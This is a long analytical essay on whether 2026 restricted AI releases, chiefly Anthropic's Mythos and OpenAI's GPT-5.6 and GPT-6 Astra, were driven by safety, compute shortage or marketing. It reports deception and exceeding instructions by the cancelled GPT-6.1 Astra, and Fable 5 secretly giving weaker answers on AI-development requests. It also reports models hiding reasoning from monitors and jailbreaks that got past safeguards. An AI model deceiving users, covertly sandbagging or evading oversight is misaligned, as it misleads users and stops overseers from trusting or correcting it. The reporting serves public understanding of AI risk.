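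Sceptics doubted that Mythos was such a sudden change. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought someone could just as well have raised the alarm six months earlier or later, according to the Financial Times' *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*. Anthropic's researchers had already claimed to have found 500 serious flaws with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. The Financial Times added that Anthropic had not fully disclosed its test results, so other researchers struggled to check them.

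Later figures suggest that Claude overrated the severity of the flaws it found. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws nearly five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, and one was a real vulnerability.

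Most of Mythos Preview's findings seem to have been real, though. By May, security firms working with Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid and 62.4% to deserve the rating. Anthropic chose the firms, but the 62.4% figure isn't far from the maintainers' own assessment. If roughly half of the flaws the model rated as serious really are, it still found thousands of serious flaws.

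### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but few of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported had known fixes by the time Fable 5 came out.

| Count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known fixes | Share fixed |
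|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard, May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| VulnCheck's count from the ledger, nearly five months after launch | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| Anthropic's dashboard, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published those for November. The middle row is Garrity's count, which leaves out findings that Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic's dashboard showed far more fixes at the time, 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. All the counts may be too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

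Most of the delay came from human work. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was and write a report before a maintainer, often a volunteer, could begin to design a fix. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

Organisations with paid security staff could fix flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its browser, nearly three times as many as maintainers were known to have fixed across all 281 open-source projects on Anthropic's May dashboard. The head start probably helped companies like Apple and Microsoft much more than it helped volunteers.

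Defenders also had little time. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so those it notified on April 7 had until July 6. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 27 days before that deadline. If Anthropic's condition for a general release was that defenders finish their work, it released the model much too early.

In April Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". If the safeguards worked, Fable 5 would be of little use to attackers, while defenders would keep a version without those limits, so the number of unfixed flaws would matter less. If people could get around the safeguards, attackers would have a powerful new tool while most of the flaws on Anthropic's list were still unfixed.

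The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the restriction. This is embarrassing for a company that considered the model too dangerous to release, but it is better evidence about Anthropic's competence than about its motives.

### Whether Anthropic could have served everyone

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing models. It had tightened Claude's limits at busy times in March, and The Information reported that its products were becoming less reliable as its server capacity fell behind. Amodei said in the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had planned for computing to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate equivalent to roughly 80-fold growth over a year.

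Mythos was also expensive to run. In the draft announcement it accidentally exposed in March, Anthropic wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". This is the strongest evidence for the capacity explanation, because Anthropic wrote it before critics accused the company of disguising a shortage as caution.

The price gives a rough idea of how much computing a general release might have needed. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If it also took five times as much computing, and a fifth of all Claude usage had moved to it, that fifth would have needed as much computing as all Claude usage did before. The other four-fifths would still have needed 80% of the original amount, so Anthropic would have needed 80% more computing in total.

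Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic could not have met the demand if it had released Mythos to everyone. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but also suspected a shortage of chips. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this suspicion had become more common by May, partly because of Anthropic's reliability problems, though Anthropic maintained that safety was its only motive.

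When Anthropic proposed to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, White House officials worried that it lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing down the government's own use, which included the National Security Agency's. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Amodei has also said that Mythos used only a tiny fraction of the company's compute.

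Both replies could be true without answering the critics. The White House was asking about 120 organisations, whereas Schneier was talking about a general release. A model limited to 50 organisations will use a small share of a large company's computers, however much computing each answer takes. The $100 million in credits was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue at the time. These figures don't show how much computing Mythos would have used if millions of people had been able to choose it.

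However, a shortage of computers does not fully explain the way Anthropic restricted Mythos. Anthropic could have sold it to any developer at $125 per million tokens, or more, and left it out of its monthly subscriptions, similar to what OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5. A lab that was only short of computers would also have limited how much its partners used the model, rather than what they used it for. The shortage explains well why ordinary subscribers didn't get Mythos in April, but the model's danger better explains why Anthropic turned away companies that would have paid the full price.

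The government's objection was another obstacle from late April. Anthropic still had only about 50 partners on May 22, and some of the companies it had hoped to add may have been waiting for the government rather than Anthropic.

### Publicity and the approaching share sale

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He had an interest in saying so as the head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which announced a similar restricted model a week after Mythos. Critics had made much the same accusation against OpenAI over GPT-2 years earlier. But the restriction did bring Anthropic attention that would have been hard to buy. The US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the country's largest banks to discuss the risks Mythos exposed.

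Some companies reacted much as the economic theories of scarcity predict. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. The Economist reported in *Release tension* (2026) that a few days after the launch, the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. But exclusivity may not have been the attraction, since a bank that believes attackers will soon have such tools has a practical reason to want them first. The Financial Times pointed out that software companies without access would be at a disadvantage if customers began asking whether their products were "Mythos-vetted".

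Anthropic also had reason to impress investors, because it was reportedly preparing for an initial public offering. According to the Financial Times, investors worried that AI models were becoming interchangeable, and a model that nobody else could match or buy was a useful answer. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was a responsible safety initiative and also great brand-building, because it appealed to corporate security executives.

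Anthropic's valuation rose from around $380 billion in early April to $965 billion by the end of June, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos may explain some of that rise, but the business was already growing very fast. Annualised revenue more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year and reached $30 billion by early April, before customers could have paid much for Mythos.

Amodei defended the restriction by saying that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially, but that the company held the model back because of the cyber risks. This defence is more persuasive if Anthropic had spare computing capacity, because it then gave up sales, which a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have been reluctant to do. If it could not have served many more customers, it gave up very little. Anthropic's credibility on safety therefore depends partly on its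 disputed claim that compute was not a constraint.

Anthropic's attempt to expand the programme is some evidence against the marketing explanation. Three weeks after the launch, the company wanted to more than double the number of organisations with access, but the government objected. A company that valued exclusivity above all would have waited longer to expand. Still, the expanded programme would have included only 120 organisations, very few compared with Anthropic's total number of customers.

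Anthropic listed Mythos at five times the price of its best public model and later charged less than half as much for Fable 5. This reverses the textbook strategy of charging too little at first and raising the price later. Credits made Mythos free to partners up to a limit, but no one else could buy it. We can't tell whether the $125 list price was above or below the market-clearing price, because Anthropic never sold Mythos on the open market.

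The credits look more like free samples for influential customers. Those customers could confirm that the model was as good as Anthropic claimed, and some might pay for it once the credits ran out. Anthropic could have profited from this by selling a similar model to far more people, even though the price fell. The free usage also had a security purpose, since many open-source maintainers could not have afforded to scan their code at the list price.

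### Copying, and the choice of partners

The Economist saw three commercial advantages in restricting access: it keeps rivals from copying the model, saves computing power and brings influence over customers. Anthropic had complained in February that three rival labs were collecting millions of answers from its models. With only about 50 known organisations using Mythos, it could hardly have overlooked anyone doing the same.

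But Anthropic had sold its earlier models despite the threat of copying. Opus 4.6 stayed on general sale after the February complaint, and Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter to catch distillation instead of a list of approved users. Anthropic may have been more protective of Mythos because it was more valuable. Still, the company has not given copying as a reason for the April restriction, and there is no direct evidence that it was one.

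The safety and commercial reasons for preventing copying of Fable 5 are hard to separate. Anthropic argues correctly that a copied model might reach the public without safeguards, but the copy would also compete with Claude. Some users were more suspicious of another restriction. When Fable 5 detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch (Fortune, 2026). Such a limit might slow down both dangerous AI research elsewhere and Anthropic's competitors.

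Some of the launch partners had close business ties to Anthropic. Emily Chang, who interviewed Amodei, named four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, among its biggest backers. Amodei also mentioned recent deals to buy computing capacity from Amazon and Google. But so many people depend on these companies' software, chips and data centres that almost any list of organisations whose security matters to everyone else would include them. It would also include the Linux Foundation, another launch partner, which is not an obvious choice for a lab that wanted to please its most lucrative customers.

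Access to Mythos was also a less valuable favour because partners could not use it for general programming, which was what many of Anthropic's customers most wanted from Claude. This limit weakens The Economist's argument about influence as an explanation for the April restriction. The magazine suggested that companies might abandon independent programming tools such as Cursor, which let them switch between different labs' models, if the best models worked only in the labs' own products. But during the preview, no product offered Mythos for general programming.

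### How the restriction ended

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and everyone else could use Claude Fable 5. The two differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, having said in April that it did not plan to.

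Anthropic considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" only 18 days after writing that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Dianne Penn, the product executive, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" about the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic's launch announcement described months of work on them rather than a breakthrough in those 18 days.

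There is evidence that Anthropic was working on safeguards. In April, the best Claude model on general sale, Opus 4.6, had none that blocked cyberattack requests, so Anthropic had no existing ones to apply to Mythos. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Before releasing Fable 5, it invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on almost any request. They spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief initial test.

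Anthropic also admitted that it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. The filters sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required 30 days' storage of everything customers sent to the model, so that it could investigate attacks. Both measures would have annoyed some customers and neither made the model look more desirable, so they suggest that Anthropic was worried about misuse. They don't show that the safeguards became good enough only in June.

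Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was at least comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases. Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit on each token. But the reduction is what we would expect if the company had made the model more efficient, which its March draft had said it must do before a general release.

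Capacity was still limited in June. Developers who paid by the token could use Fable 5 without restriction, but Anthropic included it in monthly subscriptions only until June 22. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until Anthropic had "sufficient capacity" to include it again. Offering two free weeks before charging is also a common sales tactic, but Anthropic had described its capacity problem in much the same way in March, when it had no subscription to promote.

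Security risk and limited computing power could each have been enough to prevent a general release of Mythos in April. Judging by the draft, Anthropic would have waited for a more efficient model before a wide release even if Mythos had posed no security risk, though it might have sold Mythos to developers at a high price in the meantime. With unlimited computing power, it would still have waited for better safeguards, judging by what it wrote in April and May. Both reasons had apparently become less pressing by June, so we can't infer from the release date which mattered more.

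The IPO is a third possible influence on the release date. Anthropic had filed for it confidentially just over a week before releasing Fable 5, and a successful new product would have helped it attract investors. This gives the company a motive for ending the restriction early, but accusing it of that is different from accusing it of inventing the danger in April. If the filing hurried the release, the danger may have been real and the safeguards not quite ready.

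The two dates are close together, but this is weak evidence of a connection because Anthropic released models so often. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Fable 5 all came out in the first 160 days of the year. If they had been evenly spaced, a random date in that period would have had about a 50% chance of falling within ten days of a release. Fable 5 was a more important release than the others, so the timing is slightly stronger evidence than this estimate implies.

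In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology newsletter Stratechery began by sympathizing with the cynics, because Anthropic had released a version of the supposedly dangerous model after two months. After using Fable 5, however, Stratechery found it plausible that the model really was better at finding and exploiting flaws and that the cautious release was justified. The bigger worry was whether the safeguards would hold. Shortly after the launch, someone found a jailbreak that could give users access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, and the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had warned on June 9 that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed only to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

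## What did the restricted releases after Mythos show?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it feared misuse, was probably short of computing power and was preparing to sell shares. Later launches that year are easier to interpret because some of these motives were missing. In two cases the government asked for or imposed the limit, and in another OpenAI abandoned a model without offering it to anyone.

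| Model | Who could use it in 2026 | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public by early May, with safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security teams from May 7 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public from June 9, nobody from about June 12 until a few days after June 26, then the public again | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations from June 26, the public from July 9 | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
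| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from September 3, subscribers later | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody, because OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI |

### A rival model on general sale

In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders.

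Anthropic expected that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On April 30, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

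Anthropic soon gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better at this. If both had a 45% chance of success each time, a gap of at least three would occur about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, so it may really have been the better model.

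Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out in May that OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale. The public version had strict safeguards, and only vetted defenders could get a version with fewer. Anthropic had no such safeguards ready for Mythos in April. The two launches may therefore have differed more because of how ready each company's safeguards were than because of how dangerous the models were.

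GPT-5.5 also made Mythos less exclusive. Anthropic still waited almost six weeks after the institute's report to release Fable 5. If it had restricted Mythos mainly for prestige, it would have had less reason to continue once people could buy a similar model elsewhere.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Altman's change of tone

On May 7, a few weeks after Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", OpenAI began offering its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It refuses fewer security requests than GPT-5.5 so that authorised testers can use it to check systems' defences by breaking into them. It still refuses to steal passwords or attack other people's systems, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders*.

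A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the restriction on GPT-5.5-Cyber. The model is a more permissive version of one that OpenAI was already selling to everyone, so each answer should have cost about the same to produce as one from the original.

One reading is that Altman criticised Anthropic for competitive reasons and then copied it. He announced on X that the new model would go only "to critical cyber defenders", which sounds much like Anthropic's description of its own programme. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had all been launch partners for Mythos. OpenAI may have wanted some of the attention that Anthropic had just shown a restricted security model could attract.

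The more charitable reading is that OpenAI's policy had hardly changed. It had started its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. It also restricted only the version with fewer refusals, whereas Anthropic had withheld the whole model, so Altman could consistently object to Anthropic's approach and defend his own. OpenAI also said that the initial preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT-5.5", which it would be unlikely to say if it were using exclusivity to promote the product.

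The charitable reading better explains the programme's design. The programme had already grown to thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams, compared with about 50 organisations for Mythos, and a company trying to make its product look exclusive would probably have admitted fewer. But the charitable reading doesn't explain why Altman dismissed Anthropic's caution as marketing when OpenAI was also restricting its most permissive models because of possible misuse.

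### Limits that the government wanted

A few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take both models offline, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

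Two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests support that description. On a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview scored 74.2%.

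OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but refusing would have been risky because the government had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

A shortage of computing capacity does not explain the restriction on GPT-5.6 well. The preview covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest, which cost a fifth as much per token as Sol, the strongest. A lab that was only short of capacity could have released Luna to everyone and held back Sol. OpenAI also said so when capacity was the reason for a limit. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced the preview, said that a faster version of Sol would go to selected customers at first while OpenAI added capacity.

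Neither case is good evidence of a marketing plan. We can infer that a company wants a shortage only if it turns away customers it is free to serve. Anthropic lost customers it already had while it was trying to impress investors. OpenAI complained that the government's process "keeps the best tools from users", and did not name the 20 or so organisations with access. A company seeking prestige would probably have named some, as Anthropic did with its launch partners for Mythos.

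But the government may not have delayed GPT-5.6 by the full 13 days between the preview and the general release. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people before the wider launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan. It also said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain how people might use the model. Without the government's request, OpenAI might have chosen a larger group of early users and still released the model to everyone at about the same time. The White House cleared the release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

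A restriction can also bring prestige to a company that didn't want to be restricted. By intervening, officials signalled to the public that GPT-5.6 was in the same class as Mythos. They don't profit from OpenAI's sales, so their judgement is more convincing than OpenAI's advertising. News coverage then described a powerful model that only government-approved customers could use. OpenAI could benefit from this without having planned it. Favourable publicity after a restriction is therefore weak evidence of why a company restricted its model, including in the case of Mythos.

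Outsiders also can't assume that a company dislikes every limit the government requests. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described US policy since Mythos as an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules". Under such a system, a lab that isn't ready to launch could welcome a request to wait and let the government take the blame. OpenAI's public objections make this less likely for GPT-5.6, but its customers would also have wanted to hear those objections.

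### GPT-6 Astra and the subscribers who had to wait

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

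OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the launch. It reported that in its tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of getting at least one past Astra, compared with 93% for Sol. Astra was much harder to trick but still far from secure on its own. OpenAI also monitored high-risk users across conversations, which should help it catch people who keep trying.

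OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, giving access first to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the model got perfect scores on three very difficult benchmarks. Most paying ChatGPT users couldn't use it. Altman apologised the next day for a "messy" rollout and said that wider access would start with subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan. OpenAI also gave paying subscribers a usage reset for each day they waited, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026).

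The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, called the launch "a marketing event, not an availability date", but conceded that a staged release is a reasonable way to manage capacity and risk. Neither capacity nor risk explains why OpenAI announced the model before it was ready to serve its subscribers. OpenAI could have tested Astra with the same organisations for a few days and then announced it to everyone. News of the model might have leaked during the test, but announcing early also let OpenAI claim the lead over its competitors sooner.

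The compensation is evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to create demand by making people wait, since a company doing that would have little reason to compensate them. OpenAI seems to have been more concerned with keeping its existing customers happy, which fits theories in which firms favour loyal buyers. The resets also suggest that it wasn't desperately short of computing power, because they let subscribers use its other models more. However, ChatGPT had a broad outage at around the same time, and a lab that expected trouble serving everyone would have had reason to start with a small group.

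Possible misuse better explains why OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder simulated network than the one Mythos had broken into in April. It had stronger security controls, and unlike in April, AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

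GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not find it able to break into fully hardened targets.

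These results suggest that OpenAI's August warning was more than advertising. They also support its decision to vet people who wanted a version with fewer safeguards. They do much less to explain why subscribers had to wait for the ordinary version, which had those safeguards switched on.

The length of each model's preview is also a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. The government wanted GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 organisations, and the model reached the public after 13 days. Astra was much more capable, yet at its launch OpenAI expected to give subscribers access within days. Astra's better safeguards may justify some of that difference.

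### A cancelled model and the fears of employees

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and exceeded people's instructions without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

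Scarcity created for branding would be an odd explanation for OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, since nobody could buy the model then or later. OpenAI opened no waitlist, and it confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The reason was also unflattering, because few customers want a model that deceives them. Anthropic, by contrast, had said that Mythos was too good at finding flaws in software, which its customers wanted to do.

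OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Businesses will not leave a model to work alone if it exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done. In this case, safety concerns and ordinary quality control would have led to the same decision.

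OpenAI's loss from the cancellation was also limited, because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra and had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by late November. But cancelling was still expensive, since OpenAI had already paid to train the model and lost the chance to offer an improvement in October. This makes the cancellation a more convincing sign of concern about safety than a preview that lasts a few days.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about more powerful models that neither company had released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring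 them. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

These accounts are hard to dismiss as company publicity, because some of the employees also accused their executives of being out of touch with the risks and feared those executives would put profits first. But the employees may own shares in their companies, which could rise in value if investors believe the labs have extraordinary technology in reserve. They may also have political reasons for speaking. The technology writer Michael Parekh, playing devil's advocate, suggested that such warnings might be the next best way to slow AI development if governments won't (Parekh (2026), *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*).

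Keeping a model inside the company would also serve other interests. Competitors couldn't copy it by collecting its answers, the company's researchers could use it to build the next model, and the company would avoid the cost of serving the public. Parekh calculated that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, worth about $1,250 at the highest current list prices. A subscriber who used everything a $200 monthly plan allows would use about 3 million in that time. If the most impressive results require that much computing, few subscribers could see them even after a general release.

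Safety would not fully justify keeping such a model in-house. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Outsiders would have trouble checking either the danger or the delay, since the public knows very little about models that the labs don't sell.

### Who carried out the attacks that autumn, and with what

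Both labs had cited the risk of cyberattacks as the main reason for their restrictions. In late September, almost five months after the institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, software makers were issuing patches at record rates. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed time to adopt the new tools.

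On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to software that automates hacking, which people were combining with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that labs run on their own computers. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a successful attack on the European Commission in October.

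The rise shows that the labs were right to expect criminals to use AI for hacking. It is weaker support for restricting the best models, since many attackers apparently managed with cheaper ones. In May, Schneier on Security had already linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that could find flaws as well as Mythos if the user gave it more help. Automated hacking software may now provide some of that help.

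The attackers also didn't need the ability that made Mythos unusual. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI could find in minutes a forgotten password or digital key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Restricting Mythos gave defenders time to fix previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but a patch from Microsoft or Mozilla doesn't help a company that has left its own keys exposed.

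This doesn't prove that the restrictions were useless. Attackers with unrestricted access to Mythos or GPT-6 Astra might have done far more damage, but we can't observe what would have happened. The NCSC treated the results for the Astra models as serious, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

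But the attacks do show how much a lab's restrictions can miss. An illegal reseller's customers avoid the lab's identity checks until the lab discovers the reseller and closes its accounts. A lab can't cut off access to an open model this way, because anyone can download the weights.

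## Can an outsider tell safety gating from marketing?

Outsiders can sometimes tell safety gating from marketing, more often for one part of a launch than for the whole. They can explain fairly well why Microsoft chose the order it did for the Bing queue, and why OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities from the public, but they can't say with any confidence how much safety and marketing each contributed to the restriction on Mythos Preview.

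An outsider can infer almost nothing about a lab's motive from a waitlist alone, because the lab might have opened it to attract attention, save computing capacity or prevent misuse. To tell these motives apart, the outsider needs details that would be much more likely under one than under the others.

### How far a clue should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an observer's beliefs about the motive. The observer gives each possible motive a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the clue if that motive were the real one, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

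Suppose, for illustration, that branding, limited capacity and safety are the only possible motives and seem equally likely. If a lab would open a waitlist with probability 0.9 whichever motive it had, seeing a waitlist leaves the probability of each motive at one third. The result would be the same if the probability were 0.1, because even a very surprising clue doesn't help distinguish between motives if it is equally likely under all of them.

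Now suppose the lab gives the full model only to users it has vetted, and puts a filter on risky requests. A lab might do this with probability 0.1 if it wanted a branding shortage, 0.2 if it lacked capacity and 0.7 if it feared misuse. The probability that safety was the motive is then

(⅓ × 0.7) / (⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.7) = 0.7.

Safety has risen from one third to 0.7, while capacity has fallen to 0.2 and branding to 0.1.

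Someone who distrusts the lab would draw a different conclusion from the same clue. If they started with probabilities of 0.6 for branding, 0.3 for capacity and 0.1 for safety, they would end with 0.37 for safety and about 0.32 for each of the others. Their view would have changed considerably, but they still wouldn't know which explanation was right.

An observer can easily count the same clue twice. A lab that vets people for a permissive version of a model nearly always filters the ordinary version, because otherwise nobody would need vetting. An observer who treats the vetting and the filter as independent clues, and applies the same probabilities a second time, will put the probability of safety gating at 0.91 without having learned anything new. Sceptics can make the same mistake with heavy press coverage, excited investors and nervous bankers, which may all result from a single announcement.

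Labs can also learn what observers look for and imitate it. If a lab that wanted publicity would vet and filter with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same clue would raise the probability of a safety motive only to 0.5. The best clues are therefore expensive or awkward to fake.

Finally, the calculation can't favour a motive the observer left out. The GPT-5.6 preview was most likely small because of a government request, which is not one of the three motives in the example. An observer who considered only those three could have become very confident in a wrong one.

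### Details that separate the motives

A lab may keep its price low and ration access either for branding or because it is short of chips, so whether customers can get in by paying more is a better test. A lab that only lacks chips should accept the offer, since a higher price deters some users and helps pay for more computers. A lab that fears misuse should refuse, because criminals could pay too, but a lab that wants a visible queue may also refuse.

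A lab could confuse observers by setting a high list price and giving most of the usage away. Prices can be hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to mislead. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra, a smaller version, was listed at half those prices. OpenAI described Terra as "2x cheaper" than GPT-5.5, so Sol apparently cost the same as GPT-5.5, the weaker model it succeeded. OpenAI may have underpriced Sol, but competition would explain the price just as well.

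The choice of early users is often more revealing. A lab limiting access to build its brand would want people with an audience. A lab short of capacity would favour customers who pay the most per unit of computing, or admit people in the order they signed up. A lab limiting access for safety would want people whose identity it can check and who have a good reason to use the risky ability.

A large company on the list of users is weak evidence of a lab's motive, because a lab could choose it for safety, revenue or publicity. Microsoft, for example, has software to protect, money to spend and a famous name. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are better evidence of a safety motive, since they bring a lab little revenue or publicity. But a lab could still add a few of them to a list of its best customers for appearances. If officials choose the users, the list is little evidence of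 the lab's motive. Altman told employees that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

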